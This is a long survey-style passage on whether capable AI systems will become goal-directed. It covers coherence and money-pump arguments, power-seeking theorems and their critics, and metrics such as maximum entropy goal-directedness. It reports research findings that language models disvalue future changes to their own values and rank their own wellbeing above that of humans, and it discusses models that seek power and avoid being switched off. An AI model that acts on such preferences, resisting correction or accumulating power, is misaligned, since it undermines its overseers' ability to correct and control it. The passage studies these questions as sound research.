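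She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not made humans coherent, and people still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. She also notes that the argument may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

Shah largely agrees with her. He accepts that coherence can turn a system with weak goals into one with strong goals, although he doesn't know how large the effect is. But he objects to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. He finds it plausible that even a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions from a store of specialist knowledge, wouldn't care about anything.

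Ngo objects that nobody has explained what it means for a real system to have the preferences that Grace's argument relies on. Grace tentatively suggests that something inside a system counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo replies that this again defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's objection still applies. He compares expected utility to a video game character's health points. Health points are clearly related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but real people don't have them. Another commenter replied that a theory of health points could still help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver, just as he thinks utility functions are a poor guide to designing a mind.

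Ngo's problem is less serious when someone else's preferences determine what counts as a loss. The gym assistant's owner can see that $6 a week is too much without knowing what the assistant wants, if anything, and can replace the assistant with one that wastes less. This kind of pressure, which Grace also mentions, should make assistants better at serving their owners' goals, but they don't need strong goals of their own for that.

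### Goals as the best way to predict a system

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez counts a system as goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser, because doing so either saves effort or makes for a shorter program. This test doesn't require finding preferences inside the system. By this test, the twitching robot is not goal-directed. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot just as well as one that models the world, works out the effects of every possible twitch and picks the one with the highest utility, and the printing program is shorter. A chess program is goal-directed because, as in Dennett's example, assuming that it wants to win saves effort.

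Fernandez then argues that most systems that pass will seek things like computing power and their own survival. An observer who knows a system's goal better than its behaviour can often best predict what it will do by imagining having the same goal, and someone with almost any goal would want those things. He also expects most systems more intelligent than the observer to pass, but doesn't argue for this.

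Shah replies that the same reasoning would apply to laptops. Many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Another commenter points out that the definition should count mice as goal-directed too, and suggests that a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it becomes a more powerful optimiser. This seems right, but it means that passing Fernandez's test isn't evidence of danger, just as passing Kenton and colleagues' test wasn't.

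### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem supports the coherence argument. Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems as proof that a system is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley went through the cited theorems and found that none proves this.

The most famous is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It proves that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

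- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X to Y when each is mixed with the same chance of something else. The choices in the Allais paradox violate this condition.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

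This theorem doesn't mention losses. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky believes is the real argument for expected utility, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Other theorems prove that someone whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences.

Shah thought Thornley was being unfair, since every theorem has conditions and a plain English summary can't list them all. But they agreed that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if it has complete preferences and never pursues a dominated strategy. The question is then whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences.

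Someone can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and it violates completeness.

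A is the egg with the extra dollar, A-minus is the egg alone, and B is the album. The system prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A-minus, while A needs a higher utility than A-minus. The system also seems open to exploitation. If it has A and somebody offers B in exchange, it might accept, because it doesn't prefer A to B. It might then swap B for A-minus for the same reason, which would leave it with a dollar less than it started with.

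However, the system's preferences never forced it to make these trades. Thornley proposes that it never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once the system has given up A for B, it can't take A-minus, so it keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

Thornley proves that this holds more generally for a system that has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the system turns down X to choose between Y and Z. It would do so only if at least one of them, say Z, wasn't worse than X. The rule could force the system to choose against its preferences only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X while the system preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, which contradicts the assumption that it wasn't.

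The rule requires the system to remember which options it has turned down. It may choose A-minus over B if A was never available, but not if it turned A down. A utility function over the three prizes can't represent this dependence on past options. A utility function over whole histories could, but it could also represent any other behaviour.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them. They picture such a system as a group of subagents, each of which can veto a trade. Suppose the system has A and has no preference between A and B. It can swap A for B, and then swap B for A-plus, which is better than A. If it trades only when it prefers what is on offer, it refuses B and never gets A-plus. They argue that the subagents would do better to agree in advance to allow some of these trades, and that such agreements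 fill the gaps in the system's preferences. Thornley replied in the comments that they had considered only one decision rule, which he calls a *myopic veto rule*. A system that compares whole sequences of trades could accept B to get A-plus, and wouldn't need to rank B against A to do so.

One of Thornley's critics asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful AI system with incomplete preferences. Other commenters suggested a system that copies human values, including their gaps, and one that does nothing in unfamiliar situations. They added that comparing every pair of options may take more effort than it is worth, and that filling the gaps carelessly could create circular preferences, which do make a system exploitable. So a system can avoid losses without maximising expected utility, but nobody in this debate has shown which kind of system training tends to produce.

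### From coherence to danger

Coherent preferences don't make a system dangerous. The mouse that makes one move in the icy maze can have coherent preferences and no reason to resist being switched off afterwards. One of Shah's critics replied that coherence arguments lead to real predictions once we know which resources a system needs. For example, a bacterium searching for food has limited energy, and experiments could test whether it spends that energy consistently. Shah agreed, but pointed out that this depends on knowing facts about the bacterium, whereas he was criticising an attempt to infer danger from intelligence alone.

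A coherent system is dangerous only if it also cares about outcomes that extra resources would improve, and cares about them more than about the harm it would do to people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem makes the second condition precise. Suppose the agent can lose at most *c* in utility from what happens to the region where people live. If it could gain more than *c* elsewhere by taking resources from that region, every optimal plan uses the region, even if the agent cares somewhat about the people there.

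Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, answers that the designers decide how much the agent cares about each region. If they give the human region a high weight, the same mathematics favours moving resources into it. He also distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power, which writers on instrumental convergence tend to conflate. Money would help Thorstad reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity depends on the still stronger claim that many AI systems would pursue power to that extreme.

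### The power-seeking theorem

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to show that most goals favour keeping one's options open. Their proof works by counting. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off permanently or enter a room with two spots and move freely between them. The three states, off and the two spots, earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step in some order, which gives six possible assignments. An agent that maximises reward switches itself off in the two assignments where being off earns the most, and enters the room in the other four. If the room had ten spots, being off would be best in only one out of eleven assignments.

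Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for the current state, *V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from that state on, including *R*(*s*), and the average is over the possible reward functions. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step. In the example, the power of being off is the average of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2. An agent in the room always gets the larger of two rewards, which averages about 2.67.

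According to the general theorem, if the futures an agent can reach from one state include a relabelled copy of those it can reach from another, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards give the first state more power than the second as give it less. A related theorem shows that, under some further conditions, moving to the state with more options is also optimal at least as often. Since being switched off leaves only one possible future, most shufflings favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

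Thorstad tests the theorem by imagining that designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the room, so most shufflings now favour entering it. For example, if Dreamland has three states and the room has two, the best state is in Dreamland in three-fifths of the shufflings. A sophisticated agent might realise that Dreamland's states are much the same and treat them as one. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument about being switched off fails too. Alternatively, most agents really would enter Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to make them safe.

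The second possibility is less reassuring than Thorstad suggests. Agents tend to choose Dreamland when their rewards are shuffled at random, but an agent trained to run a factory is rewarded for running the factory, not for counting sheep. This is also a reason to doubt that we can learn much from the original theorem about agents that people train for a purpose.

Thorstad makes a similar point about morality. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffled the moral values of these acts at random, most shufflings would favour harming her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to do so. AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so he thinks anyone who expects advanced systems to ignore moral reasons needs to give an argument. He also objects that the theorems model agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but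 with minds much simpler than a human's.

His critique weakens the theorem as evidence that AI systems will probably seek power, but it isn't evidence that they won't. A system may be able to represent human morality without being motivated by it. The count would be more worrying if designers had little control over which goals a system learned, and their degree of control depends on how training works.

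### What is proved and what is guessed

The argument from avoiding losses to dangerous AI combines theorems with guesses about training and about how systems might modify themselves.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Circular preferences fit no utility function over the options | Proved |
| Preferences that meet the four conditions can be represented by expected utility | Proved |
| More options are at least as good under most shufflings of reward | Proved, for the agents in the model |
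| Training gives capable systems preferences about outcomes | Guess about training |
| Inconsistency costs enough that training removes it | Guess about training |
| Systems notice their own inconsistencies and rewrite their preferences | Guess about self-modification |
| The result is complete preferences, and not a rule like Thornley's | Guess about both |
| The goals that systems learn resemble randomly shuffled rewards | Guess about training |

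How much a system loses through inconsistency depends on how often it meets trades that exploit that inconsistency. A commenter on Grace's essay pointed out that a simple trick for avoiding one particular money pump might remove most of the pressure to become consistent. For instance, a system with circular preferences could keep them but refuse to pay for anything it had already owned. Grace also isn't sure that an inconsistent system should, by its own standards, want to become consistent, though she guesses that in practice such systems often would.

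Designers could also train for consistency directly. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes giving AI models made-up choices and penalising answers that no single set of beliefs or preferences could explain. For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit per unit staked that someone betting against the model could guarantee. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70%. A bettor who stakes half a unit against each makes 0.15 units whichever way the coin lands, so the penalty is 0.15. The penalty is zero when the probabilities add to 100%.

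Andrews suggests testing consistency only while a model plays a single role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that its answers in different roles should agree. A model could therefore pass every test without having one set of preferences across all its roles. He also stresses that the penalties don't determine which goals a model has, and that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible beliefs and goals.

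## Measures of how far behaviour fits a goal

Psychologists who study animals use *outcome devaluation* to tell goal-directed behaviour from habit. They train an animal to work for a reward, make the reward worthless to it, and see whether it keeps working.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported the classic experiment in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then put some of the rats off the lever food by injecting them with a drug that made them ill after eating it, and put the others off the free food in the same way. When the rats returned to the lever, those put off the lever food pressed it less than those put off the free food.

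The lever gave no food during this final test. If it had, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing brought something unpleasant. Without food, a rat would hold back from pressing only if it combined two things it had learned separately: that the lever produced this food, and that this food had made it ill.

The amount of training also matters. In 1982 Adams found that rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses cut back after he devalued the food, but those that had made 500 kept pressing much as before. Before the devaluation, both groups pressed the lever, and "the rat wants food" would have described either. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) draws on psychologists' distinction between goal-directed behaviour, which selects actions by their outcomes, and habit, which runs automatically and responds little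 to what the outcome is worth.

Moving the cheese, as in Kenton and colleagues' test, changes what an action leads to, while devaluation changes only how much the animal wants the result. In both tests, the experimenter has to guess which outcome matters and be able to interfere with it, which is hard with an AI system whose goals nobody knows. Several researchers have therefore tried to calculate how well a goal accounts for observed behaviour.

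### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea of choosing the stance that predicts best into a calculation. A *device*, in their sense, is a system that an observer describes by a rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* is a system that an observer describes by what it optimises. The calculation starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

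P(agent | behaviour) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device))

Here *M*(agent) is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals considered, and *M*(device) is its probability averaged over all the reactive rules.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which are the possible goals. The agent hypothesis gives the triangle some probability of making a wrong move at each step, and the calculation averages over different error rates. Under the device hypothesis, each move depends only on what is directly ahead and on the previous move.

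The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability each hypothesis assigns to a path. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 2.3 means one hypothesis makes the path ten times as likely as the other.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
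| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 92.14 with one fixed goal, 30.30 if the goal can change |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path favours the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1. The roundabout path to the blue balloon favours it by nearly 100,000 to 1, although the triangle wasted 30 steps. The blue balloon is hard to reach, and a simple reflex is unlikely to get there even by a bad route. A system can therefore be inefficient and still give strong evidence of a goal.

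The path that changes direction is the most relevant to the difference between fixed-objective agents and other systems. When Orseau and colleagues consider only agents that keep one goal throughout, the triangle's movement favours the device hypothesis by about a trillion to one. When they allow the goal to change occasionally, the same movement favours the agent hypothesis by hundreds of trillions to one. An observer who considers only fixed goals could therefore mistake a system with changing goals for one that has none.

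The method has a similar problem with the random path. It gives a 92% probability that the path came from a device, but only because the device hypothesis predicts the path slightly less badly than the other hypothesis does. The method has no third option for behaviour that neither hypothesis explains.

A wider choice of hypotheses can make agents harder to distinguish from devices. Suppose a device can be any computer program, with shorter programs more probable. Some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so every agent is also a device, with a program longer by the fixed length of the planner. That length limits how strong the evidence for an agent can become, however long the observer watches. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect, but then everything may start to look like an agent, because the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time its planning takes. Orseau and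 colleagues suggest offsetting this with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. Whether a system is judged to be an agent then depends on how heavy a penalty the observer chooses.

Some systems are close to the line whatever the choice. A thermostat has equally short descriptions as a reflex (heat when the room is too cold) and as a goal (keep the room near the set temperature). By contrast, for the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. The network can play well by reacting to the current position without searching ahead, so on this account a system can be an agent without planning.

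### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The probability that something is an agent is different from the degree to which a goal explains its behaviour. A probability of 0.5 would mean that the observer couldn't tell whether the thing is an agent, not that half of its behaviour served a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of degree called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG).

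The measure starts from a utility function that the system might be pursuing. For each level of success that any policy could reach, from the worst to the best, one finds the policy that reaches exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. (*Entropy* is a measure of randomness.) This produces a family of predictions, one for each level of competence, which assume nothing about the system except how well it does. One then picks the member of the family that best predicts what the system really does, and compares it with a blind guess:

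MEG(π) = max over π′ of the average of Σ [log π′(*d* | *x*) − log(1/*n*)]

The sum runs over the system's decisions. In each one, *d* is the action taken, *x* is the information the system had, and *n* is the number of actions available. The average is over what happens when the system follows its policy π, and π′ ranges over the family of predictions.

Take a mouse that can tell whether the cheese is on its left or its right, each equally likely, and that goes whichever way it chooses. There is no ice this time. Say it turns towards the cheese with probability *p*. The best prediction from the family also gives probability *p* to turning towards the cheese, so with logarithms to base 2 the score in bits is

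1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A mouse that turns towards the cheese half the time scores 0. One that does so 80% of the time scores 1 − 0.72, or about 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their last two scores are 0.19 and 0.69. The score rises slowly at first because four right turns out of five are fairly weak evidence that the mouse isn't guessing.

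A mouse that always turns *away* from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour depends just as strongly on where the cheese is and the family of predictions includes policies that do as badly as possible. MacDermott and colleagues point out that multiplying the score by −1 whenever a system does worse than chance would distinguish the two mice, but they leave the sign out for simplicity.

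The mouse with the stiff leg scores 0 on the same test. It always turns right, so it turns towards the cheese half the time, and no prediction based on wanting or avoiding cheese does better than chance. If the goal can be about the turn itself, the mouse scores a full bit. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing what it does, as in Shah's construction. The measure avoids this only if the person using it keeps the system's own actions out of the goal. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little.

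Scores add up over decisions, so a mouse that makes twenty such choices correctly can score 20 bits. The score measures the amount of evidence, not the percentage of behaviour that serves the goal. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, as it should.

Suppose a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state of the world. A theorem about instrumental goals shows that the system then scores at least as high for goals about the intermediate state as for goals about the outcome. If the mouse can get cheese only by reaching a certain square, it scores at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese. An observer who wants to detect a plan for next week can therefore look for signs of it tomorrow. But the observer cannot tell from the score whether the system wants tomorrow's result for its own sake.

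MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares, with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the system towards the cliff. An optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8. A policy that acted at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4, and one that did so half the time scored 0.2. The drop is probably this steep because random slips can send the system over the cliff as easily as into a harmless square, whereas any policy in the family that does better than chance makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A system could therefore pursue a goal and still get a very low score if it makes mistakes at random.

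When the utility function is unknown, a program can search a large class of functions for the one with the highest score. For the policy that slipped a tenth of the time, the search found a function that scored 26.1, more than ten times the score for the reward the policy was meant to pursue. The search can miss the highest-scoring function, so its result is a lower bound. For the optimal policy, it reached only 34.3, although the true reward scores 37.8.

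A low score may also mean that nobody tested the right goal. Because the measure covers only the situations a system encounters, two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring again after changing the environment might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

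### What a model could do and what it does

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might want the cheese badly and still get a low score. Lack of ability can look like lack of a goal, a problem that Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also raise against purely behavioural measures. Everitt and colleagues try to remove it by measuring ability separately. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

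GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with the system's abilities − random performance)

A system that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it does badly by other standards. A system that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean the experimenters had underestimated the system's abilities.

The tasks involve stacking imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest one, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from a set of three, four or five. The model isn't given their heights, but it can measure each block any number of times. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 10 cm block that is 1 cm, and averaging four readings reduces it to 0.5 cm.

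Everitt and colleagues test how well a model can measure by giving it a separate task in which it only has to report the height of one block. They record its errors, then simulate a builder that makes similar errors about every block and stacks the two that seem tallest. The average height of the simulated towers is the best the model's abilities should allow.

As an invented example, suppose that two blocks picked at random from a set of four make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. The simulated builder averages only 16.8 cm because of its measuring errors, and the model's towers average 16.2 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

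There are three other main tasks:

- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible.
- *Plan and execute*: choose such a division and then build it, while a fifth of the moves go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- *Combined*: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

The separate tests for these also measure how many arrangements a model can generate, how accurately it evaluates them, whether it picks the best one, and whether it can build a given arrangement.

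Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They appeared to fall short only on the two tasks that required measuring, and the margins were too small to be certain. Several models scored as fully goal-directed on the cognitive effort task and lower on other tasks.

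The models fell short mainly because they measured too little. All eight took fewer readings per block when measuring heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but went ahead without them. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, more than any block's true height. It then built a poor pair of towers. In another run, the same model took ten readings, eight of them on the two blocks that looked tallest, and built the best tower possible.

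A model might do worse on a larger task simply because it handles long texts badly. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the three Gemini models through the separate steps in one long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the full explanation. However, Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse in some of the longer conversations.

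High ability didn't guarantee a high score. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was all they had to do, but were no better than the other models at combining planning with building. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in much the same order on a further test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower of 15 blocks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. However, all the tests used blocks, and they would like to see hundreds of tasks in tens of domains before treating this stability as established.

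The researchers also tried to change one model's motivation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it did far worse than its abilities allowed. The discouraging prompt resembles devaluation, and a purely habitual system should have ignored it. But the rats in the devaluation experiments got no hint that they should press the lever less, whereas the model may have taken the prompt as an instruction to make less effort.

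The score depends on the model doing its best in the separate tests. If a model is also careless when it has only one block to measure, the simulated builder is careless too, and the model's score comes out too high. The model must also understand how the steps fit together, or bad planning would be mistaken for lack of effort. The records suggest that the models nearly always understood this, although some needed prompting to see that their first arrangement might not be the best.

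Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Developers may also have trained the model to keep its answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A model that stops early might therefore be only partly goal-driven, or it might be pursuing a mixture of goals that includes saving time, and it would get the same score in either case. A score below 1 is not always a fault, since Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles require partial goal-directedness, such as making money but not by fraud.

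### A classifier on network activations

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy. The first is to pick one at random from all possible policies. The second is to pick a reward function at random and find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They define a policy's goal-directedness as how many times more likely the second procedure is to produce it than the first. A stricter version compares policies for *sparse* rewards, which are given in only a few situations, with policies for rewards spread over every situation, because sparse rewards should favour planning further ahead.

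Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large network, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate them. In small artificial environments with ten states, the most useful feature was whether a policy ever chose to stay where it was. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed tended to stay in place less often and keep more options open, which fits Turner and colleagues' theorem about power.

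For language models, the researchers used an analogy. They trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from their errors on every *token* (a word or part of a word), and others from only one random token per text. The classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from their *activations*, the numbers inside a network as it processes text. It still ranked models in the right order after training on a different set of problems, and it placed models that had learned from ten tokens per text between the two kinds.

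Xu and Rivera's results, which they call preliminary, are weak evidence about goals. Predicting one random token takes no more planning than predicting all of them, and a model that learns from fewer tokens also gets less training. The classifier may therefore have detected how much the training had changed each model.

### Mice, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that goal-directedness is an objective property, test these measures on several awkward cases. In the first, the mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Wandering at random is then as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They conclude that any system would count as goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence.

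MacDermott and colleagues give a partial answer by proving that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in a maze without cheese, so the score doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. This is true, but it matters less if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does. A maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese, so testing for that goal requires a maze that contains some.

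The next case replaces the mouse with a stone, which can't move. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the same theorem may handle this case, and suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method could too, because it accounts for ability. But a stone's best possible performance equals random performance, so the method's formula divides zero by zero. The method therefore gives no result for a system without relevant abilities, though hardly anyone would need to measure one.

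In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. If utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, every policy does equally well and the score is again 0. But the mouse's choices still affect its route, so the score can be above 0 if utility also depends on the route or the time of arrival. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that the result depends on how somebody chooses to describe the situation. MacDermott and colleagues say much the same about their choice of variables.

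Measuring how well behaviour fits a goal is harder when two mice want the cheese and each watches the other, because what one should do depends on what the other will do. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has failed to smell it. MacDermott and colleagues' definition covers a single decision-maker in an environment that doesn't reason about what the decision-maker will do. One could treat the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the environment, but the score would then apply only to a contest with that particular rival. Methods from game theory can handle both mice if one assumes, for example, that each plays its best response to the other, but the amount of calculation then grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious gap for AI systems that deal with people and with one another.

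The last objection concerns how finely to specify a goal. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour, and many matches would fit both. Someone may want cheese with olives but not cheese alone. The grid with the cliff shows this problem in practice. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated an optimal policy for it. The policy scored 18.9 for that goal but 35.4 for the utility function that the search program found, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal square. Fewer policies do well at reaching only the squares the policy headed for, so success at that narrower goal counts as stronger evidence. The measure thus gave a higher score to a narrower goal than the one that had produced the policy.

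An experimenter could separate the two goals by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether the system heads for the others. But this policy is a fixed list of moves calculated for the original grid, so it might fail to find a way round even though the program that calculated it would have found one. In that case it would resemble a rat that goes on pressing after 500 rewarded presses.

Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to observe systems in realistic simulations with other agents and look for features such as persistence, without first assuming a goal. They acknowledge that the simulations could go out of date as people find new uses for AI. They would also accept measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided that whoever uses them states the assumptions and applies them only in suitable settings.

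## Experiments on the consistency of language models

Most of the measures above need a researcher to name a goal first. Another approach is to ask a language model thousands of times which outcomes it prefers, and see whether one utility function fits the answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this and found that more capable models answer more consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied models' mistakes and found that models often fail differently each time they try the same task, and that larger models are sometimes worse in this respect. The first result makes language models look increasingly like agents with goals, and the second less so, but one concerns stated preferences and the other concerns mistakes, so both could be true of the same model.

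### Choices between outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias towards one letter. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked only about those likely to be most informative.

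They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose each outcome half the time.

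The 23 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of Llama with up to 405 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or earlier. More capable models had more decisive preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their remaining choices better. The largest models showed circular preferences, the kind that money pumps exploit, in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. Their preferences about gambles also fit expected utility theory more closely. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

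Another test measured whether models value some outcomes as a means to others. Each of 20 scenarios had two starting states, such as working hard or not, and two final states, such as being promoted or not. If promotion has a utility of 1, no promotion has a utility of 0, and hard work leads to promotion 70% of the time, then hard work should have a utility of 0.7. Larger models' preferences fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers assumed unrealistic probabilities, with hard work making promotion less likely, so a good fit wasn't automatic. However, a model could also fit the pattern because it learned from ordinary text that hard work is good, without working out what hard work leads to.

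Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the preferences carry over to other kinds of question, though the utility function failed to predict many answers.

No developer is likely to have wanted some of these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their own values had changed, as instrumental convergence would predict. But they were more opposed to gaining power by force, and the researchers say their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

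One finding goes against the general trend towards consistency. When the researchers offered GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 now and other sums later, its choices fitted *hyperbolic discounting*, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. More capable models fitted this pattern better. Suppose a model divides the value of a sum by one plus the number of months it has to wait. It would choose $1,000 now over $1,500 in a month, which is worth only $750 to it. But it would choose $1,500 in 13 months (worth $107) over $1,000 in 12 months (worth $77). If it could reconsider that second choice after a year, it would switch to the $1,000. A model's preferences can therefore be inconsistent over time even if they contain no cycles at any one time.

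### Rewording the questions

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes affected the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the answer labels from A and B to pairs such as Red and Blue, and placed the questions after long records of software work. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

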